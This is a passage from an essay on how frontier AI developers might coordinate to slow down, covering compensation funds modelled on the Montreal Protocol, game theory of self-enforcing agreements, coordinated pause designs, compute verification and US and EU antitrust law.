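The purpose of the fund is to close what Tan's 2025 model of the race calls the "suicide region". Each developer starts racing when its value passes

I/[(1 − 2S)π]

but deployment is worth more than it costs only when that value passes

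[I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]

Here I is the cost of deployment, S is the follower's share of the market and π is the chance that deployment is safe. D does not appear in the first formula because a catastrophe hurts the leader and the follower equally, so it gives neither a reason to let the other go first. With I = 10, S = 0.2 and the numbers above, π is 39 percent. Developers start racing at a value of 42, but deployment is worthwhile only above 995. Safety research would have to raise π to 99.3 percent to close the gap between those two values.

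Kapelko proves that the gap eventually closes if deals continue and little of the research makes models more capable. Doubling the number of deals can shorten the wait by as little as a factor of 1.4. If too much of the research improves capabilities, no number of deals will close the gap, so Kapelko wants the matchmaker to measure how much each project improves them and refuse projects above a limit. The scheme must also begin early, because developers already inside the gap, as both are in the example, may deploy before it closes.

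The matchmaker could admit only developers that had signed a speed rule, which would make its deals a reward for signing. But the deals would also speed up the work the rule was supposed to slow.

### The Montreal Protocol's fund

Governments successfully used compensation in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Many of these chemicals were used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and developing countries faced the expense of replacing them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990) contains an amendment, agreed in London that June, that acknowledged these countries' need for special provision. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, richer countries pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance, meaning the extra expense of following the rules.

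The countries agreed to this before they knew what it would cost. In the talks before the London meeting, Brazil, China, Egypt and India were still working out their own costs, and the Ozone Secretariat records that the chairman found the results too preliminary to add much. The treaty left the amounts open and set up a committee with balanced representation of payers and recipients to decide how to spend the money. When the countries themselves cannot reach consensus on the Fund, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both payers and recipients.

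The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* lists what the Fund may pay for, including new equipment, patents, retraining, and factories that have to close early or stand idle. The committee can set cut-off dates for factories, which discourages anyone from building one to be paid to close it. It also takes into account any savings from the new technology, so a country should receive its net cost.

By the end of 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026, the Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. It counts 510,094 tonnes of chemicals phased out since 1991, weighted by how much they harm the ozone layer. It also reports spending $295.6 million since 2016 on reducing hydrofluorocarbons, replacement chemicals that spare the ozone layer but warm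 the climate.

For AI developers, the closest equivalent would be a fund that paid for audits, safety tests and idle chips. Inspectors can check these costs against invoices, as the Fund can with a factory, but no invoice would show the largest loss a leading developer might suffer, a lower chance of winning the race. Countries that accept the Fund's money change how they make refrigerators, and they don't give up a chance of dominating the world economy by doing so.

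The Fund's recipients were also poorer than its donors, and helping them did not put the donors at risk of losing a race. Under an equalising rule, followers would have to pay the leader, which may be richer than they are and could use the money against them later. The Fund is more like an agreement in which leading developers pay smaller ones to stay below the frontier.

Compensating developers would also require much larger sums. In eleven months, Anthropic reportedly entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion. If a slowdown wasted a tenth of that amount, the loss would be more than eleven times the total the Fund approved in 35 years.

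Even a successful fund can run short of money. Donors provided a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported. In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat announced a $695 million package, but only $360 million of it was new money.

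A leading AI developer would worry about a similar cut, because it could not easily recover its lead if the payments stopped. It would want the money at the start, while its rivals would want to pay only as long as it kept to the rule. The rivals could give a neutral party the full amount at the start to release in instalments, but they would then face the earlier problem of finding the money before anyone has won the prize.

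## Promises that bind only if others join

Compensation can cover what a developer loses under a rule, but the developer may still do better by staying out while others follow it. In the race between A, B and C, C was in this position when A and B could adopt the proportional rule without it. C would not lose by signing, so A and B have no loss to compensate. C stays out because it benefits from their restraint either way. Developers can also worry that they will hold back while nobody else does.

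### Which agreements hold together

Economists who study environmental treaties call an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives an example with five countries that works equally well for five developers.

Each of five developers either holds back its work or races. When one holds back, a catastrophe becomes less likely, so all five gain 3, but the one that holds back also loses 4. If z developers hold back, each of them gets 3z − 4 and each of the others gets 3z. A developer acting alone would lose 4 to gain 3, so without an agreement they all race and get 0. If all five held back, each would get 11.

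Barrett assumes that members choose what is best for them as a group and then keep their word. A single member would therefore race, but two or more would hold back.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 11 | – | 12 |

Only an agreement between two developers is stable. If one of them leaves, the other goes back to racing, so the developer that left loses its payoff of 2. If a developer leaves a larger agreement, the remaining members keep restraining themselves, so it saves 4 and loses only 3. An outsider has no reason to join the two members, since it would get 5 instead of 6. The five developers together get 22 from the stable agreement, compared with 55 if they all restrained themselves.

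In this example, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit, here 4/3. If restraint cost 13 instead of 4, the number would be five. No member would leave, because the other four would then lose 1 each by continuing and would give up restraint too. But full cooperation would be worth only 2 to each developer. Barrett finds more generally that large self-enforcing agreements hold only when there is little to gain from them. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already found that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource.

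The number of countries that sign depends on the model. The FAO, the United Nations' food agency, describes a version with ten countries in which members of the agreement cut more pollution as their number grows. Three countries sign, which raises the ten countries' combined benefit from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

There are only five or six frontier developers, but even five can be too many to sustain an agreement. That depends on whether the others would abandon restraint if one left. If one developer racing ahead would ruin the benefits of restraint for everyone, as in the stag hunt with five developers, all five can keep to the agreement.

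In theory, developers could also sustain a larger agreement by threatening to race forever after any breach. But if one of the five broke the agreement and then returned to restraint, the other four would get 3 each by continuing to punish it and 11 each by forgiving it. The FAO points out that the players know this in advance, so the threat is not believable. Barrett allows only threats that the others would want to carry out, and under that restriction the largest stable group in this example is again two.

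### The freedom to stay away

Coase's argument that people will bargain their way to the better outcome depends on all of them taking part. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that if bargaining is really voluntary, each person first decides whether to take part, and only those who do can make a deal. In their model, the outcome can range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient.

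The game with five developers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each decides separately whether to attend the talks, and those that attend agree to restrain if there are at least two of them. A developer gains 2 by attending if exactly one other does, because there would be no agreement without it. It loses 1 by attending if two or more others do, because the others would restrain anyway. If all five attend with the same probability, attending and staying away are equally good when that probability is about 45 percent. There is then a 26 percent chance that too few attend for an agreement, and less than a 2 percent chance that all five attend. Each developer expects 4.5, instead of the 11 it would get if all five restrained.

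Dixit and Olson also find that even very small bargaining costs prevent the efficient outcome. Suppose restraint costs 13, so all five developers must take part, and each gains 2 if they do. If attending the talks is free, no developer can lose by going. If it costs 0.5 in lawyers and management time, a developer should attend only if it sees at least a 25 percent chance that all the others will.

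Paltseva and Ellingsen reach a similar result with a different model of negotiation in *Confining the Coase Theorem*. Two players always reach an efficient contract, but with three or more, some may stay out of the negotiation to benefit from what the others agree. They note that this problem disappears if people do not have the right to take every action they please. A law that banned frontier training without permission would have that effect, since a developer that stayed out of the talks would no longer be free to race.

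People cooperate somewhat more than Dixit and Olson's model predicts. In an experiment reported in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, letting people choose whether to take part reduced efficiency, but by less than the model implies, particularly in larger groups.

### Signing on condition

A conditional commitment is a promise that takes effect only if named others, or enough others, make it too. Many treaties contain such a condition, called a minimum-participation clause. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) explain that if too few countries join, a country cannot lose by joining, because the treaty will not be in effect.

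A promise that binds only if others join removes much of the difficulty of the stag hunt, where each developer had to be confident that every rival would restrain itself. If an agreement among five developers takes effect only when all five sign, a developer can sign without that confidence, because it remains free to race if any rival refuses. It still has to believe that the other signatories will comply, and inspections can help with that.

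A conditional promise should depend on what the other developers sign, not on what they have already done. If five developers each promised to pause once the others had paused, all five could keep their promises without ever pausing. An agreement that takes effect on a fixed date, provided enough developers have signed, avoids this.

Conditions are less effective against a developer's wish to stay out while the others restrain themselves. Suppose restraint costs 4 again, and the agreement takes effect only if all five sign. If they all sign, each gets 11, which a developer that refused would lose if the condition held. But the other four can still get 8 each by going ahead without it, compared with nothing if they give up, so they have good reason to drop the condition. The one that refused would then get 12, and a developer that foresees this may refuse. It would have no reason to refuse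 if the other four could bind themselves not to go ahead. At a cost of 13 they wouldn't need to bind themselves, since four developers would lose by going ahead.

If the agreement needs signatures from only four of the five developers, each would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign. Barrett describes the decision to join as a game of chicken, in which each player wants the others to give way but all do badly if nobody does. This problem differs from promise-breaking in the prisoner's dilemma, because five completely trustworthy developers might still hold out, each hoping that the other four will sign. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more members than their participation clauses require, and suggests that these clauses help countries coordinate more than they deter free riding.

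### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an unusual conditional promise, often called the stop-and-assist clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. (The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

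OpenAI's charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough to success and whether its values are good enough. OpenAI asks for no promise in return. If it kept its promise, the race would have one fewer developer, and in Gan's model that slows the others. But OpenAI would first have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead and safe, and a company that considers itself the safest developer will rarely conclude that. When leads last only weeks, it is also hard to tell who will finish first.

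In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards were not good enough for what one of its models could do. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results, and the promise did not depend on rivals pausing too. However, the 2024 version said Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world.

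Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. In Gan's model of three developers, one that holds back alone loses a lot and removes much less risk than a common rule would. But the new condition depends on Anthropic's position in the race, not on what its rivals promise. A rival that wants Anthropic to pause would have to fall behind first, because offering to pause at the same time would not meet the condition. If every developer adopted the same condition, none would pause while they were close together, which is when racing is most dangerous in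 Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers pause some of their work when a frontier model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons. The model's developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would do the same with their own similar models. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

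| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Developers publish the results | Nobody, but the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
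| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, through fines | The regulator, advised by the auditor |

In the voluntary version, a developer that reports a failed test may end up pausing alone, so it has a reason not to test too carefully. In the other three versions, the same report also stops its rivals, so the leader, whose model will probably fail first, loses less by reporting honestly. But Alaga and Schuett warn that if developers use different auditors, one that is lagging might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

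They think a mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. One auditor would apply the same tests to every developer and would probably be less biased than a developer testing its own models. But developers may not want to give a single organisation the power to cost them billions of dollars, especially if its decisions require judgement.

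Alaga and Schuett leave open which results count as failing and which models count as similar. Those definitions would determine which developers the rule holds back. If only models as capable as the failed one count as similar, the leader may pause alone while the followers catch up, so the rule is equalising. If all frontier models count, every developer stops and the rule is closer to proportional. If negotiators left these definitions to the auditor, they would give it control over who keeps the lead.

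### Making a promise binding

No court can force countries to obey a treaty, but Barrett points out that firms can write a contract that courts will enforce where cooperation between them is legal, so their agreement need not be self-enforcing. Courts don't monitor compliance, so another developer has to bring evidence of a breach, and the usual remedy is money. Alaga and Schuett note that a developer could choose to pay the penalty and carry on. A contract also binds only the developers that sign it.

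A shared auditor can measure what a model can do and, with enough access to records and staff, check whether a training run has stopped, but it cannot test a model it does not know about. Protecting whistleblowers would help uncover such models, because a large project is hard to hide from the people working on it.

A standards body or industry association can make a promise a condition of membership. Alaga and Schuett suggest this for the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Such a body can check whether its members have the right procedures and have reported their test results. Its harshest punishment is expulsion, which will not deter a developer that gets little from membership.

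A government could require a licence to train frontier models, or a cloud provider could make customers accept a limit before renting them chips. A developer that broke these conditions could lose the licence or the chips and have to stop work, which is a greater threat than a penalty it could treat as a business expense. The cloud provider can measure how much compute a customer uses but may not know what the compute is for. A regulator with powers of inspection can find out more.

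Checks built into AI chips might eventually verify how developers use their compute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed security processor that would sit beside each chip and produce verifiable statements about what the chip had done or would do. In principle, this could help show that a data centre had kept to an agreed limit on training.

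But the processors can't be used to monitor chips that lack them. Aarne and Petrie also want international oversight of chip factories and a registry of relevant chips and data centres. They suggest that inspectors thoroughly test about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of them. Small amounts of unregistered compute would probably remain available. Hardware checks also can't detect a researcher's new idea, so they are better suited to compute caps than to a ban on all capability research.

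### How compute growth shortens the time to respond

A pause becomes harder to sustain as developers acquire more chips, even if all of them comply. In the two-country model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan finds that the time the follower needs to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months to 5.7 months during a two-year pause. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, the leader has to discover this and respond within that time, which Gan calls the response window.

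A country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly resumes and the other does not respond in time, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Inspectors discover secret work at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance that they do so within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country resumes as well and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore does not pay if

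2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

This requires mw to be at least 0.383, which means a 32 percent chance of discovery in time.

Inspections cost each country 27 times the monthly discovery rate, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. The discovery rate can therefore be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. At that rate, the window has to be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months once 18.9 months have passed. From then on, enough inspections to deter cheating would still be possible, but they would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

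| Assumption | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to resume | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

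Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so the table is better evidence of which factors matter than of how long a real pause would last. Even where the pause holds, it relies on each country to weigh the odds of discovery. At the lowest rate of discovery that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Racing also remains an equilibrium, so two countries that could sustain a pause may still fail to start one.

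The threat to resume also has to be believable. When Gan uses the risks from the wider scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would initially rather keep waiting than return to the race. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement holds only until month 10.4. A developer known to fear the race could have the same difficulty, because a rival may doubt that it would resume racing.

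### From countries to companies

The basic mechanism Gan describes would also apply to agreements between companies, though Gan does not model them. Developers that paused research would still receive the chips they had ordered, so any of them could later catch up faster. They could prevent this by also freezing chip purchases, but that would be expensive for a company with years of purchase commitments.

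Gan's dates are less transferable to real developers. The follower in Gan's model is six months behind, while the median lead on Epoch AI's index was about seven weeks. Even if inspections cost half as much as in the basic example, the pause needs a response window of about 3.4 months. When developers are level, any secret progress puts a cheat ahead, so whether the pause holds depends on how large a secret lead must be to decide the race. In Gan's version for equal countries, the pause holds until month 12.4 if a cheat needs a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, but never holds if six months of progress is enough.

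Companies have better means of enforcing an agreement than countries do, though. In Gan's game, the only punishment for cheating is that the other side resumes. If a court also fined the cheat 1.5 when inspectors caught it in time, the same calculation would shorten the necessary window from 6.9 months to 3.8. Embedded evaluators are also likely to be cheaper and quicker than inspectors who must negotiate access to another country's secret facilities. But an agreement between companies is more fragile than Gan's example in one respect, because their leads are short.

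### Developers outside the agreement

In the game with five developers, a developer gains only 1 by staying out of an agreement that would go ahead without it, so a penalty of more than 1 on outsiders would make all five join. The Montreal Protocol penalizes outsiders by restricting trade between members and non-members. Barrett contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol, which had nothing to deter free riding.

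The AI equivalent of trade restrictions might be to deny advanced chips, cloud computing or government contracts to developers that don't join. Developers cannot do most of this themselves, so governments or suppliers would have to be willing to bear the cost. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. For example, a chip company's threat to cut off customers would not be very believable if doing so would lose it billions in sales.

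Open-weight publishers have an extra reason to refuse a coordinated pause. Members must be able to restrict access to models that turn out to be dangerous, so Alaga and Schuett say that participating developers should not publish the weights of frontier models at all. A company whose strategy is to publish them would have to give up that strategy as well as pause occasionally. If it refuses to join, other developers can cite its refusal as a reason to stay out too, since the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier.

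Members could answer part of this objection by agreeing in advance that the pause ends if an outsider comes within a set distance of the frontier. They would then risk losing only part of their lead. But an outsider that wanted the pause to end could end it by moving faster. Members would also need to keep testing the outsider's models, which is easy for published weights and much harder for a secret foreign project.

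As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, Amodei says that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. Gan's two-country model gives some idea of where that limit might be. In the scenario considered here, every developer in the leading country puts the same share of its compute into capability research while the follower races. At 0.06 percent, the best share without a foreign rival, the follower overtakes them after 13.6 months. At 2.5 percent, they stay ahead and the chance of a global catastrophe is 57 percent, compared with 80 percent if they race. If they use 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety, the chance of a catastrophe is 41 percent.

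In this model, a foreign rival justifies slowing down less, but not racing at full speed. The benefit is smaller if the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes. The chance of catastrophe is then 99 percent in a race, 83 percent at the 2.5 percent share, and 86 percent with the extra safety research.

The leading country's developers could slow down more without being caught if the follower learned less from them. Gan finds that the follower takes 2.9 months longer to catch up if it absorbs the leader's discoveries at half the rate, but only 1.3 months longer if its own research capacity grows at half the rate. Protecting research secrets better would therefore help a domestic agreement last, although it conflicts with rules that require developers to publish their safety work in full.

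Foreign developers might also make an agreement of their own. In the game with five developers, if two American companies restrain themselves under one agreement and two Chinese companies do so under another, each of the four gets 8. A company that left would get only 6, because its partner would go back to racing, so both agreements are stable. A single agreement between the same four companies would not be stable, because a member could leave and get 9 while the other three kept to it. With two agreements, the five developers together get 44, twice as much as with one agreement between two of them. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports a similar result for environmental treaties, where a second agreement makes a noticeable difference when there are few players but very little when there are many.

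## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

An agreement that benefits every frontier developer can still be illegal, because it may harm others. Customers might pay more or wait longer for better models, and new companies might be kept out of the market.

An agreement that is a Pareto improvement among the developers can still be an ordinary cartel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developers together sell 100 million subscriptions at $20 a month, and each subscription costs $15 to provide. Their combined profit is $500 million a month. If they agree to sell only 80 million and the price rises to $25, their profit rises to $800 million. The customers who stay pay $400 million more. The 20 million who leave valued the service at $22.50 on average, $2.50 more than they paid, so they lose another $50 million. In total, the developers gain $300 million a month and their customers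 lose $450 million.

A speed rule can hurt customers in a similar way, but it may also benefit them by making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, society as a whole would gain if the restriction improved safety by an amount worth more than $150 million a month. American courts may refuse to count that safety benefit.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. Courts use two main tests, which Felstead (2025) describes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without hearing any justification. These include agreements to fix prices,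 divide up markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

A developer that loses a private antitrust case must pay three times what the plaintiffs lost, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so the contract's penalties for cheating would not deter it. Companies would then lose one of their main advantages over countries, which is that courts can enforce their agreements.

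### How courts might class each kind of rule

A speed rule looks like a restriction on output, because competitors agree not to develop or sell something. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court would see a great difference between an agreement to slow capability development together and an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company decides its own timetable. The joint research agreement is a procedural rule, which a court would probably judge under the rule of reason.

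Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. The table shows his views on the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause and on ordinary safety cooperation.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
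| Developers test each other's models or share incident reports | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
| Each developer contracts with one auditor, whose findings stop them all | Uncertain, with a case for the rule of reason |
| Developers contract with each other to pause | Serious risk of per se illegality |
| A law requires the pause | No violation |

The auditor version is the hardest to classify. Each developer signs only with the auditor but promises to stop when a rival's model fails a test, so one company's failure still reduces another's output. Felstead thinks objective tests and an independent auditor would help the developers argue that the rule of reason should apply.

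Recent cases about hotel prices suggest that sharing information through an intermediary may not protect competitors from antitrust claims. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fixed room rates by supplying private data to the same pricing software. In 2025, a different appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels. But if an auditor told AI developers only whether a model had passed, it would reveal much less than price and booking data do.

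The measures that make a pause reliable also make it easier to attack in court. To rely on each other, developers need firm commitments, a duty to report failed tests, inspections and penalties. As Felstead points out, a plaintiff could use all of these to prove that an agreement existed. A pause that each developer could end whenever it liked would be safer legally, but developers could not rely on their rivals to keep to it.

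Paying developers to slow down, or penalizing companies that don't join the agreement, can create further legal risks. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that a drug company may break competition law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper version of its drug, so paying a leading developer to hold back would invite suspicion. If developers persuaded chip suppliers to cut off companies that refused to sign, they might be accused of a group boycott, which courts sometimes treat as illegal per se.

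OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safe rival and start assisting it raises a similar problem. OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but it would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it. Felstead thinks doing both might count as an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

### The safety defence

Developers would want to argue that a slowdown protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to compete on price, and the society argued that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a court could not consider whether competition itself was harmful. It added that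 although cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also do serious harm, judges could not protect the public by giving their makers monopoly privileges.

A pause could fail even under the rule of reason, because courts applying that test weigh benefits to competition, and a lower chance of catastrophe is not obviously one of them.

AI developers could try to distinguish the case by arguing that the engineers banned price bidding on every project, simple or dangerous, whereas a pause could apply only to models that had failed a test. Felstead adds that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause because AI risks are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The argument about the pause's narrower scope seems stronger, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer, and the Court still rejected the society's argument.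 The scale of the danger does differ, but a judge would have to decide that a large enough danger changes what the law allows courts to weigh.

Courts have held other agreements illegal despite the parties' good motives. Holland & Knight cites a 1990 case about lawyers in Washington, D.C., who jointly refused to take poor defendants' cases until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though better pay might have improved the defendants' representation.

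An antitrust case against American carmakers shows how companies can misuse cooperation on safety. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution-control equipment for cars. The carmakers had agreed to share their patents on this equipment without royalties, and allegedly also to install new devices only on dates they had all accepted. They denied wrongdoing and settled later that year through a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license their patents freely.

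The case ended without a trial, so no court ruled on whether the carmakers had broken the law, and the decree is not a binding precedent. AI developers can also argue that a pause would hold back the dangerous product until the safety work was ready, whereas the carmakers allegedly held back the safety equipment and kept selling the cars.

The comparison is less favorable for procedural rules. If developers agreed that none would adopt a safeguard before the others, their agreement would closely resemble what the Justice Department alleged against the carmakers. They could avoid this by setting minimum standards that any of them may exceed. Sharing discoveries can also reduce the incentive to make them. Once the carmakers shared their patents, none could gain much of a lead by inventing a better device. In Gan's model, publishing all capability findings slows the AI race in the same way.

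### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. But it allows an agreement that improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and substantial competition remains.

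EU law gives a safety defence somewhat more room than US law does. In 1999, the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, and it counted the environmental benefit to society. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. A pause on dangerous models looks more like the washing-machine agreement, but a pact that stopped all frontier development might leave too little competition to be lawful. The EU's special rules for joint research also suit a pause poorly, because they are meant partly to bring new products to market faster.

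### What existing protections cover

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research by requiring courts to judge it under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture can also limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. Felstead thinks joint safety tests would probably qualify, but a pause might not, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. He suggests amending the Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, end after a set time and are open to review. Holland & Knight likewise considers the Act only partial protection.

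Until December 2024, companies had more guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for enforcing federal competition law. The agencies' guidelines included "safety zones", and a research collaboration could qualify for one if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. A pact among all the frontier developers would be unlikely to qualify, because it is supposed to leave nobody racing outside it. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none after the comment period closed in May.

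Developers can also send a proposed agreement to the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department may say that it does not presently intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to say. Even if it says it does not intend to sue, it can still do so later. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would add to the uncertainty.

### What a waiver or a statute would add

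A waiver from the agencies would have much the same weakness as a review letter. The agencies can promise not to sue, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that they cannot create an exemption that Congress has not enacted. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust cases. The agencies' guidance might persuade a court, but the court would not have to follow it.

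Congress could go further by exempting some cooperation between AI developers from antitrust law. A 2015 law already exempts companies' exchanges of information about cybersecurity threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for AI. It would cover exchanges of "information or assistance" to prevent the risks of frontier models. This would protect a developer that warned a rival about a dangerous capability, but it is less clear whether it would protect two developers that agreed to stop work. An exemption meant to cover agreements to slow down would need to mention limits on development explicitly.

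The Defense Production Act may offer another route. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions the Act as a subject for further work, so it remains uncertain whether a government could use it for an AI pause.

The surest protection would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain capability levels, because they would then be obeying the law instead of making a private agreement. The companies could lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint petitions to government, even by competitors hoping to benefit. But in June 2026, Felstead saw no sign that Congress would soon pass one.

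### Whether pacing needs a waiver

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about this in September 2026. Amodei wrote in the essay setting out his three steps towards pacing that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. He asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

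Altman and Amodei may have been talking about different things. OpenAI could admit evaluators or hold itself to a safety standard without any agreement with its rivals, and could probably conduct joint tests under existing law. Amodei's second step includes limits on how developers train their models, and agreeing on those carries much more legal risk. A developer could therefore accept Altman's position on procedural rules and Amodei's on rules that limit the speed of development.

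Officials were sceptical of an exemption. Mondaq quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Former Justice Department antitrust head Jonathan Kanter said that legitimate safety collaboration needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it.

The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said the department was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he said on 17 September that no company had yet asked for a meeting. By 7 October, Koenig (2026) had reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and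 federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than a waiver for certain conversations.

The Justice Department published guidance on AI on 3 December. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as covering how companies should use AI and comply with existing laws, which is a different subject from whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down.

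### The class action

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would reduce the value of a subscription. They are asking for treble damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

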